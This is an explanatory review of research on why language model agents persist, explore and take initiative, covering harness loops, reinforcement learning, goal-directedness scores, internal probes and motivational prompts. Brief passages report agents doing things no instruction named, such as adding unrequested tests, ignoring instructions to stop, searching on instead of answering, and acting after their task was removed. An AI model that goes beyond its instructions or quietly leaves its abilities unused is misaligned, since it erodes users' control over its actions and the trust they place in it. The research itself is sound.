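# Where goal pursuit in language model agents comes from: drives, learned incentives or prompting

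## What needs explaining, and what are the three explanations?

A language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it use tools, see the results and act again. Agents do work that takes many steps, such as writing programs and searching the web. They keep working after a setback, explore their environment before they act, and sometimes start tasks nobody asked for. Psychologists would attribute the same behaviour in a person to motivation. In an agent, it has three candidate causes: an internal state that works like a drive, dispositions that training rewarded, or the instructions and software around the model.

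### One run, and the parts of an agent

Suppose a developer's billing program has a failing test. The test checks that a function for adding one month to a date turns 31 January into the last day of February. The developer types a request to fix the failure and goes to lunch.

The agent runs the test and sees that the function returned 3 March. Before editing the function, it searches for other files that use it and reads two of them. Then it makes an edit and runs the test again. The test still fails, this time because 2028 is a leap year. After a second edit the test passes, and so do the remaining tests when the agent runs them. It then writes a new test for 31 August, a date the developer never mentioned, and ends with a short message about the changes.

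Each of these steps passes through the same loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a text containing the system prompt (standing instructions that come before everything else the model reads), a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the developer's request. The model responds with either a request to use a tool or a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. If it produces only a message, the loop ends. So "keeping going" means that at each step the model produced another tool request when it could have produced a closing message.

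The model keeps no record between calls. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, and the harness replaces the text with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that some harnesses also let the model write notes to files and read them in a later session. Information therefore carries over from one step to the next because the harness supplies it again. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka credits much of the recent progress in practical systems to how people use the models, not just to better models.

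### Three behaviours an observer can count

Persistence is continuing towards a goal through delay, failure or distraction. In the example, it is the second edit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested it directly by asking models to stack 15 simulated blocks, making the tower fall at a set height, and recording whether the model tried again or gave up. They also counted how many noisy measurements a model took of a single block when each further measurement was worth less than the last. They point out that this count can mislead, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, which makes them look very persistent.

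The length of a run is an even worse measure of persistence. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that further training cut the median run on 113 programming tasks from 150 steps to 98, while the model solved more of them. Before that training, failed runs were long and ended just short of the goal, with the median one passing 86% of the tests it needed to pass. To see persistence, an observer has to look at what the agent does after something goes wrong.

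Exploration is acting to gain information when a familiar action is available. The agent in the example explored when it read the two other files, because it could already have made the edit. *CodeMidas* (2026), which describes how to make training tasks from existing code, measures exploration by counting how often an agent reads or searches files before its first edit.

Exploration and persistence can conflict. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) illustrates this with a key that jams in a lock. One failure is weak evidence that the lock is broken, because keys sometimes jam. After three in a row, the lock may well be broken, and it makes sense to try another tool. Someone who switches tools is still trying to open the door, so an observer has to record separately whether an agent keeps its goal and whether it keeps its method.

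Initiative is starting an activity or setting a goal that no instruction named. Whether the test for 31 August counts as initiative depends on the full prompt, parts of which the developer may never have seen. A sample instruction in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) tells the model to "proactively gather context, plan, implement, test, and refine". A model given that instruction is arguably obeying it when it adds the test. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to a newer model, has a sample instruction to skip new tests unless the user or the project requires them or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests miss. Adding the test may then be a minor act of disobedience. An agent with no task at all would be a clearer case of initiative.

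### How training gets into the behaviour

Training sets the model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that determines what it produces. The weights normally stay fixed during a run.

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the weights until the model predicts a large body of text well. The model picks up habits of conduct along with grammar and facts. In the study with the jammed key, for example, the researchers trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games played by a simulated player who weighed the evidence by the exact rules of probability. After each failure, the trained models switched to another tool about as often as the player had. They had learned this pattern of persisting and giving up before their training included any reward.

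Post-training then shapes the text predictor into an assistant or agent. It often begins with more imitation. *SWE-Master* (2026), a published recipe for a coding agent, first trains a model on example runs from a teacher model, then trains it with rewards. Developers also train models to use particular tools. OpenAI post-trained GPT-5.1 on tools that coding agents commonly use, and found that its purpose-built file-editing tool reduced failed edits by 35%. Some of what a harness appears to contribute therefore depends on training that prepared the model for that harness.

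Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that matters most here, makes behaviour more likely when it scores well. For programming tasks, the score usually comes from tests. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training tasks built from real code changes, each with a runnable copy of the project and tests that determine the reward. Some tests check that a repair hasn't broken anything else. The model attempts each task many times. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports batches of 16 problems, with 64 attempts at each.

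The algorithm then compares attempts at the same problem. In the version that Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, use, attempt *i* receives the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \delta}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed, $\bar{r}$ is the average over the group, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes what the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and what it wrote in the failed ones less likely. If all 64 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

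Persistence can grow under this scheme even if nobody explicitly rewards it. If most of the runs that passed included a second edit, second edits become more common. Designers sometimes intervene directly. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent that never submitted an answer a score of −1.5, below any honest attempt, reasoning that a model whose attempts mostly score near zero may otherwise settle on never submitting. They also deducted 0.25 for resubmitting an unchanged answer, which discourages mindless persistence.

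The formula implies that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that already occurs in some attempts and succeeds there. In the puzzle study, when the right switch of tools was rare before training, the model in each training run either learned it or missed it altogether. The models never learned one switch on the original training budget, but it appeared when the budget was four to eight times as large. Pretraining and luck therefore partly determine which dispositions rewards can build.

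### What psychologists mean by motivation

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition of motivation as the process that "initiates, guides, and maintains goal-oriented behavior". Older definitions are similar. *The dark side of emotion*, a review of addiction research, quotes the psychologist Dalbir Bindra, who called motivation a "rough label" for lasting states that make an animal start and continue actions leading to particular outcomes. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* distinguishes the direction of motivated behaviour, towards some things and away from others, from its level of activation, which shows in vigour and persistence.

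All of these definitions describe a function without specifying what performs it, so they can be applied to software. An agent that starts, directs and sustains its activity meets them whatever the cause, and whether or not it feels anything. The dispute is over what makes the agent behave this way.

### The three explanations

The oldest explanation in psychology is the drive. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, drives dominated thinking about reward from about 1900 to the 1970s. A lack of food or water was thought to produce an unpleasant state that pushed the animal to act until eating or drinking relieved the discomfort. In Clark Hull's version, the stronger the drive, the harder the animal works to satisfy the need. *Motivation States for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* notes that Hull's theory has trouble explaining why people climb mountains, since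 doing so meets no simple bodily need.

A *drive analogue* is a state in an artificial agent that rises with some deficit, makes the agent more active, and subsides once the deficit is gone. It has the same causal role as a biological drive but does not require a body or unpleasant feelings. If an agent has one, the behaviour it causes should vary with the size of the deficit and stop when there is no deficit left, even if the task, prompt and training stay the same.

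Animal researchers can test whether motivation affects behaviour by feeding the animal first. *Performance in a GO/NOGO perceptual task* compared a session in which trained mice had been fed with one the next day, when they were hungry as usual. Feeding changes neither the task nor what a mouse has learned, so a difference between the days suggests an effect of motivational state. The paper concluded that hunger may help a mouse learn but prevents its best performance afterwards, so success is not a direct measure of motivation.

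Feeding an agent is harder because the obvious way to do it is to tell the agent something, which changes the prompt. Supplying the contents of the two files in the example would stop the agent from looking for them, but any sensible agent stops looking for what it already has. Experimenters can do better by changing a single number in the harness's output, such as the remaining budget, and leaving every instruction the same. They can also adjust a state inside the network directly.

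A *learned incentive structure* is the pattern of dispositions a model has because training rewarded the behaviour they produce. An incentive is an expected outcome that attracts or repels. The dispositions may be only habits. This explanation does not require the stronger possibility of reward-seeking, where behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. If learned incentives shape behaviour, models with different training histories should behave differently when given the same prompt.

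The best comparison is between early and late stages of a single training run. *CodeMidas* compared such stages and found that agents explored more before their first edit as reinforcement learning went on. The increase also appeared on all three benchmarks tested. Comparing two released models is easier but less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, and added a workaround to the harness. When its engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the problem was gone. The cause must lie in the model, but the two models may differ in many ways besides the rewards they received. In Codex, this comparison would be even harder to interpret, because the harness has different standing instructions for different models.

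The *prompting explanation* is that the text and harness supplied at run time account for the goal pursuit. If so, behaviour should vary with the text and harness while the weights stay fixed. OpenAI's advice to developers gives this some support. GPT-5.1 sometimes stopped before finishing a long task, but OpenAI calls this behaviour "promptable" and says that a paragraph telling the model to persist until the whole task is done reduces the problem. Nahum and colleagues put short prefixes in front of tasks for five fixed models and found that discouraging prefixes reliably lowered effort, while encouraging ones had mixed effects on performance. Everitt and colleagues also found that motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Prompts therefore seem to reduce effort more reliably than they increase it.

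Du and colleagues provide a rare comparison of the effects of training and harness. Before they applied their own training method, the same model solved 64.0%, 62.4% and 57.2% of a standard set of programming problems in three different harnesses. After reinforcement learning, it solved 70.4%, 68.2% and 66.6%. Changing the harness moved the starting result by up to 6.8 percentage points, and training moved it by 5.8 to 9.4. Success rates reflect both effort and skill, so these results cannot settle a question about motivation, but they make it hard to believe that only training or only the harness matters.

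The table sets out what each explanation leads one to expect when experimenters change one thing at a time.

| Change | Held fixed | Drive analogue | Learned incentive structure | Prompting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepen or remove a deficit | Weights, instructions, task | Activity follows the deficit and stops at satiation | Little change, unless training rewarded a reaction to the deficit | Little change, unless the text calls for a reaction |
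| Compare early and late stages of training | Prompt, harness, task | Change only if training altered the drive | Behaviour shifts towards what training rewarded | Little change |
| Remove or rewrite instructions, or swap the harness | Weights, task | Little change while the deficit remains | The disposition shows up under many different prompts | Behaviour comes and goes with the text |

### Why more than one can be true

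Most of the "unless" clauses in the table are there because the explanations overlap. A prompt can only trigger what training made available. The prompt "Persist until the task is done" works on GPT-5.1 because post-training taught the model to follow instructions and to use the tools that persisting requires. A model that had only been pretrained might continue the text with more advice instead. The results of training also depend on prompts. Du and colleagues treat the harness as part of the environment in which the model learns, so the dispositions they train develop under particular prompts and may not appear under others.

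A drive could be learned. Hull's theory included secondary drives, such as the drive to earn money, which people acquire through conditioning. Reinforcement learning might similarly give a model an internal state that tracks unfinished work and keeps the agent active until the work is done. That state would be both a drive and a learned disposition, so the two explanations would not exclude each other.

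A prompt can even produce something that outwardly resembles a drive. The GPT-5.1 guide recommends a planning tool, a to-do list that the model updates as it works, with entries such as "Investigate failing test". The accompanying instructions forbid the model to end its turn while any item is pending or in progress. The open items therefore form a deficit, and the agent keeps working until it reaches zero. Whether this is a drive analogue depends on whether the list is what keeps the agent working. An experimenter could find out by ticking off every item while the test was still failing. If the agent then stopped, the list was sustaining the activity, and the agent had a drive analogue made of a to-do list and a few lines of instruction. If it went on editing, the list was only a record, and something else was sustaining the activity.

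Part of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing how a disposition arose with what triggers it now. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) separates the two using the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the *triggering* cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are *structuring* causes, which make moving the mouse have that effect. In the billing example, the failure message triggered the second edit. Training is part of why a failure message leads to another edit rather than an apology.

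The system prompt also belongs on the structuring side, at least for the length of one run, because it stays in the background and affects what each new event leads to. The question "was it the training or the prompt?" therefore often has no answer for a single run, since both were necessary. It does have an answer for a difference between two runs. The model explains the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in the same harness, and the prompt text explains the difference between GPT-5.1 with and without the paragraph on persistence. How much each factor matters overall will depend on how widely the experimenters vary it, so a study that tries twenty prompts on one model will tend to find that prompts matter a great deal.

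## How can a model's willingness be told apart from its ability?

A father asks his daughter to clean the kitchen. An hour later the counters are spotless but the oven is still greasy. She may not know how to clean an oven, or she may know how but not have bothered. Her father could find out by asking her to clean only the oven another day. If she does it well, she was already able to do it the first time.

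Even then, laziness isn't the only possible explanation. She may have been tired by the time she got to the oven, or she may not have realized that "the kitchen" included it. Both doubts also apply to language models, where "willingness" just means how fully a model uses its abilities.

### One early stop, several explanations

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max had a research task with several stages. The model wrote down a hypothesis, then announced that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. The run ended after four turns and about 65 seconds, before the model had run any experiments.

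*Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, attributes this kind of giving up to "the absence of intrinsic drive" and contrasts it with a cat that works at a locked food container for twenty days. But the same passage also gives another explanation, which is that the system doesn't know that first experiments usually fail because of a small bug. A very keen researcher who lacked that knowledge might quit just as fast. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that two agents finished after spending less than half of their API budget, and suggests that they misjudge how much an agent can do in a few hours.

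Whether an agent stops or keeps going does not show what it is able to do. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found that agents that had stopped often made further progress when the harness prompted them to continue, though less and less as the run went on. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), models kept reasoning about number puzzles that were beyond them, despite instructions not to.

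### A score for unused ability

Everitt and colleagues turned the father's test into a number. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and Everitt and colleagues calculate it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{actual}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{able}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $\bar{R}$ is an expected result on the task, or the average over many runs. $\bar{R}_{\text{actual}}$ is what the model achieves, $\bar{R}_{\text{random}}$ is what an agent would achieve by acting at random, and $\bar{R}_{\text{able}}$ is the best average achievable with the model's level of ability. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had misjudged what the model can do.

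Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 7 and 8 cm high. The possible towers are 13, 14 and 15 cm, so random choice averages 14. Suppose also that a model measures well enough to find the best tower in four runs out of five and the next best in the fifth, which averages 14.8. If its actual towers average 14.4, then

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{14.4 - 14}{14.8 - 14} = 0.5$$

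A less capable model that averages 14.4, the most its abilities allow, scores 1. The more capable model builds equally good towers but could build better ones.

The hard part is finding the 14.8. In the real task, each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With a single reading of each block, a model would rank the 7 cm block above the 8 cm one about 17% of the time. Averaging four readings of each cuts that to 3%, so a model has to choose to measure repeatedly.

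The researchers first asked each model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations. Each simulation took the true block heights from a real run, added one of the recorded errors to each, picked the two blocks that now looked tallest, and noted the true height of the tower they would make. The average of these tower heights is the performance to expect if the model measures as carefully within the larger task as it does when measuring is the whole task.

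They used the same approach for four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs per setting.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
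| Plan and execute | Do the same and also build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong and snippets of Wikipedia interrupt | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this with unknown heights | All of the above |

### What the score showed in 2025

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the data can't rule out a full score for them. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building a tower. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them.

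The score also separated effort from success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built about as well as they had when building was tested alone. GPT-4o was nearly flawless at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others on the full task, so it scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable about a model, at least in tasks with blocks.

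The researchers tested motivational prompts on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, with the largest effects at five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measuring ability allowed. The comparison prompt had no extra sentence, which makes it a weak control. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) found that adding an irrelevant sentence raised coding agents' share of solved tasks by 7.2 percentage points. Some of the benefit of encouragement could likewise come from simply adding a sentence.

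The individual scores are now out of date. Readers discussing *GDM paper*, Everitt and Shah's forum post about the study, already considered the benchmark saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. The study also left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies.

The gap between ability and use persists in newer models. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that the experimenters had secretly broken. The agents recognised 97–100% of the results as useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions and otherwise kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them, but when the harness made it answer, it got 114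 right.

This test is more direct than the one with blocks because it measures the ability at the moment the agent fails to use it. It also shows that unused ability can look like persistence. The basic prompt didn't say that a blank answer counted as wrong, so a few more searches may have seemed harmless. But when the researchers told three smaller models about the step limit and the penalty for a blank, they mostly waited until the last permitted step to answer. Of the newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 did better, and stopped partly in response to the evidence without prompting.

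### Does ability on the parts limit ability on the whole?

The score depends on the assumption that a model which can do every part of a task can do the whole task if it fully uses its abilities. But combining the parts may be a separate ability. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models answered every sub-question of a problem correctly but still got the whole problem wrong, a gap that did not shrink as models grew. The study found something similar in agents, and traced different errors to irrelevant cues, poor choices of the next sub-goal and failures to combine facts. Any of these would lower a goal-directedness score even if the model were making a full effort.

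Everitt and colleagues read the logs to check whether the models knew how to proceed. They nearly always did, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also tested whether the length of the text was degrading performance, by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally performed better than on the undivided task, so length can't be the whole explanation, though Gemini 1.5 Flash did get worse in some long conversations.

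Counting measurements would be a poor substitute for the score, because taking fewer can simply be efficient. In one published run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured all four blocks once and then remeasured only the two that looked clearly taller. It ended with four readings for each tall block and one for each short block, and built the best tower. The formula handles this case correctly because it compares only the towers, not how the model arrived at them.

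A more serious weakness is that the formula can detect only a difference in effort between the subtask and the full task. Suppose a model always takes just one measurement, even when finding a height is its only job. The researchers would record large errors, conclude that it measures badly, expect poor towers, and give it a score near 1, so they couldn't tell consistent low effort from limited ability. The father would have the same problem if his daughter also did a bad job when he asked her to do only the oven.

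The method therefore works best as a one-sided test. A low score is good evidence of unused ability once researchers have ruled out trouble combining the parts, but a high score is weaker evidence of full effort. Many jobs people give agents, such as finding an unknown bug, also don't divide into parts that anyone could test beforehand.

### Looking inside an agent in a maze

An agent may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings, like someone who is trying hard to get home but walks confidently in the wrong direction. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with measurements inside the network to detect such cases.

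The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights. At each step the model saw a complete text map of a grid and chose to move up, down, left or right towards a goal square. The share of best possible moves fell from 97.3% on 7 by 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in mazes. Part of that decline may come from running the model at low reasoning effort, which the researchers did because it otherwise didn't finish thinking about the hard grids even with 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).

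The researchers mirrored grids, rotated them, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't affect the difficulty, and performance didn't change significantly. One would expect this if the goal guides the model's moves and the model hasn't just learned, say, to favour going right.

A useless key did affect the agent's behavior. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In grids with two equally short routes, it collected a key lying on one of them in 67% of runs, while an agent indifferent to the key would take that route about half the time. The agent also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key.

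Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also contribute to the model's attraction to keys. The instructions for these grids explain keys and doors at length and stress, under the word "Important", that the agent must get the key before it can open a door. Running the grids again without that passage would show how much of the attraction comes from the prompt.

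To see what the model represents, the researchers trained *probes*, small networks that predict some fact from the model's internal activations. One probe reconstructed the map, identifying about 75% of the squares correctly before the model started reasoning and about 60% afterwards. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, but often missed walls.

On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that the probe had recovered. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from weak pursuit of the goal. Some of the agreement must be coincidence, since two of the four directions are often equally good in open space. The figure was 88% in grids with few walls and only 37% in mazes, where coincidence is less likely.

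Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because real routes often continue in a straight line. The activations contain rough information about the moves ahead, but far less than a worked-out route.

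### Does a readable plan cause the behaviour?

A probe's success shows that information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge predicts when the car will stop, but moving the needle won't keep the car going. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too.

Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different position. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result gives little evidence about whether the model has a plan.

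Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the same model and found a pattern of activity that predicted how firmly it had settled on a move. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as pushing them in a random direction. When the researchers instead gave the model written reasoning from a different position, it put 60–67% of its probability on the move that went with the borrowed reasoning and 13–17% on its original choice. For this agent, changing the written reasoning was a much better way to influence behaviour than changing the internal signals, even though probes read those signals easily. The signals may still matter, since the researchers tried only some of the possible edits.

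Other models give more positive results. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict with over 90% accuracy whether it would call a tool, and that altering this signal influenced the decision. This is evidence of an early decision, but not of a plan, which would connect a later target to the steps that prepare for it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that a strong causal test has to change both the target and the steps. In a maze, for example, shifting the agent's internal goal should change both where it ends up and the turns it takes on the way.

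*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that an internal goal can drive behaviour. The researchers gave a coding model a list of small jobs, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome, and looked for a signal of the next job before the model began it. They found this signal in 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. When they inserted the signal into a run that used a different programming language, the model usually did the job the signal specified, in correct code for the new language. The signal therefore behaves as a goal should, specifying what to do without fixing how to do it.

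The signal lasted for as long as the model worked on the job, well beyond 30 tokens. This is puzzling because passing information from one token to a later one uses up at least one layer. The network has 64 layers and the goal becomes readable only after layer 40, so the model could pass it on for at most 24 tokens. The researchers propose that the model instead keeps looking up the goal in the prompt and comparing it with the work done so far. To test this, they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task list when the next job was due. The model did the substituted job about 94% of the time.

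### What the score leaves open about the source of the goal

In those coding tasks the goal came from the prompt, because changing what the model read there changed what it did. A goal-directedness score can't be used to trace a goal's origin in this way, because the researchers choose the task and the measure of success, and the score measures only how fully a model pursues that goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that scores 0.5 may be poor at pursuing any goal, or it may be settling for a lower tower to keep its answer short, as training rewarded it for doing.

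The order of the eight models is stable, so the differences between them must lie in the models. But as with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, rewards are only one possible cause. The study didn't compare stages of training or vary anything like a deficit, so its scores fit a drive analogue and learned habits equally well.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the stated goal is guiding the agent. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through simulated household tasks, science tasks and online shopping, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents were free to ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, took another action anyway in 81% of its responses in the household setting, 37% in the science setting and 95% in the shopping setting. In the household setting, it nearly always acted when the next step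 was obvious, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but acted in only 29% of responses when there was a real choice to make. If the original task description had still been there, the same actions could have looked like determined pursuit of the goal.

Training can strengthen this tendency. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on example runs, then swapped in a task that the recorded action didn't fit. Later versions of the models repeated the old action more often than earlier ones. One model correctly restated that its task was to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

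These results seem to contradict the coding study, where the model kept consulting its task list, but the difference may come from the settings. The coding model could learn which job came next only from the list, whereas a model can infer the next step of a half-finished household chore from the state of the chore. To find out where an agent's goal comes from, an experimenter should therefore change only the stated task. If the behaviour stays the same, it comes from something else, such as a habit from training that the surroundings trigger.

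## Do promised rewards, threats and encouragement change how hard a model works?

Users of language models have tried to get better work by adding a promised tip, a threat or some encouragement to the prompt, much as employers offer bonuses to get people to work harder. The model never receives the money, so a promise can affect it only as text. Experimenters can use these prompts to raise the stated stakes without changing the task or the model, then check whether the work improves.

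### What psychologists expect rewards to do

Drive theory explains behaviour as a response to a deficit, such as hunger. *Incentive theory* adds that expected outcomes also motivate behaviour, which explains why someone may order dessert after a large dinner. In the 1940s, the psychologist Leo Crespi changed the amount of food at the end of a runway for rats that already knew the way. They soon ran faster for more food and slower for less, which showed that the incentive changed their effort rather than their knowledge. If language models respond to promises in the same way, offering a large tip should improve their work on any task where they aren't already performing at the limit of their ability.

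People also consider their chances. In the 1950s, John Atkinson proposed a formula for tasks where the reward is the satisfaction of succeeding:

$$T = M \times P \times (1 - P)$$

Here $T$ is the person's tendency to approach the task, $M$ is the strength of their motive to achieve, and $P$ is the chance of success as they see it. The term $1 - P$ is the value of succeeding, since succeeding at a harder task is more satisfying. When $P$ is 0.5, the tendency is $M \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25M$. When $P$ is 0.9, it is $M \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09M$, about a third as strong, and a chance of 0.1 gives the same result. A chess player who plays for the satisfaction of winning should therefore look for evenly matched opponents rather than beginners or grandmasters.

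Atkinson's formula leaves out prizes. Other *expectancy-value* theories replace $1 - P$ with whatever the outcome is worth to the person, including any money it brings. They imply that even a huge prize will do little to motivate someone who sees no chance of winning it.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's *self-determination theory* distinguishes *intrinsic* motivation, doing something for its own sake, from *extrinsic* motivation, doing it for a separate outcome such as pay. In their view, people need to feel competent, connected to others and free to choose, and a reward that feels controlling can weaken their interest in the task.

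In 1971, Deci asked 24 students to solve puzzles in three sessions and paid half of them a dollar per puzzle in the second session only. He left the room for a few minutes during each session and measured how long the students kept playing with the puzzles. In the third session, the students he had paid spent less of this free time on puzzles than they had in the first, while the others spent slightly more.

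The effect was weak in such a small group, but many researchers repeated the experiment. A 1999 meta-analysis of 128 studies by Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner found that people who expected a reward for doing a task later chose to spend less time on it, by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations depending on what they had to do to earn the reward. Praise led people to spend more time on the task. Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger disputed the conclusion about rewards. Their own analyses found harm only under narrow conditions, mainly when people already enjoyed the task and the reward didn't depend on how well they did it. They also found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks.

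Deci's effect appears after the payments stop, so comparing prompts with and without an offered tip can't reveal it. An experimenter would have to withdraw the offer partway through a conversation and watch what the model did next, because a new conversation would contain no trace of the offer.

### How motivated do models rate themselves?

Nahum and colleagues ran the broadest study of motivation in language models. They wrote 1,305 tasks, from writing a mystery story to counting to a billion, and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small models with public weights. The models rated their motivation from 1 to 100 before and after each task. GPT-4o graded all the answers from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including quality and effort.

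When the researchers asked for ratings twice, the two sets had a correlation of about 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Models rated coding tasks high and repetitive tasks low, and the type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. Ratings given before the task had a correlation of 0.33 with judged performance, and those given afterwards had a correlation of 0.41.

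The models also chose one task from each of 1,500 pairs. On average, the chosen task had a rating 12 points higher than the rejected one. The prompt told the model to do the task it chose, but the researchers cut off the output before it could start, so a model that chose a long task never had to do it.

In another version, the models separately rated interest, challenge, value, confidence in their ability, and fear of doing badly. The first three ratings rose and fell together, forming a sort of "want" score, and the last two formed an "able" score. These scores resemble value and expectancy in the psychological theories, but those theories multiply the two, so wanting something should matter more when success is likely. In the models' ratings, the effects of the two scores almost simply added together, and wanting mattered very slightly less when the "able" score was high. The 100-point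 limit may explain part of that, since a task with a very high rating has little room to gain more.

The researchers then put one of ten short prefixes in front of each task. Eight were meant to raise motivation, for example by offering $1,000 or threatening punishment. The other two described the task as meaningless or too difficult. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o.

| Prefix | Motivation rating before the task | Judged performance | Length in tokens |
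|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 5.77 | 512 |
| Encouragement | 89.3 | 5.69 | 532 |
| Reward of $1,000 | 92.5 | 5.48 | 461 |
| Threat of losing money | 94.5 | 5.64 | 598 |
| Threat of punishment | 96.1 | 5.32 | 391 |
| Task too difficult | 85.8 | 5.52 | 482 |
| Task meaningless | 67.0 | 5.16 | 305 |

Threatening punishment produced the highest ratings and some of the worst work. Telling GPT-4o that the task was too difficult also raised its rating and lowered its performance. On all models except Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the eight motivating prefixes significantly improved judged performance, and many reduced it. Gemini improved by 0.07 points when the prefix described a competition.

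Promising Gemini money lengthened its answers from 761 to 830 tokens and raised their marks for effort, but lowered their overall score, possibly because the researchers capped answers at 1,000 tokens. A model that tried to write more would reach the cap more often, and the judge would then score an unfinished answer.

The two discouraging prefixes lowered performance on all five models, but it is doubtful whether they did so by reducing motivation. One of them includes the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try hard. A model that follows instructions should do worse after reading it, whether or not it has anything like motivation.

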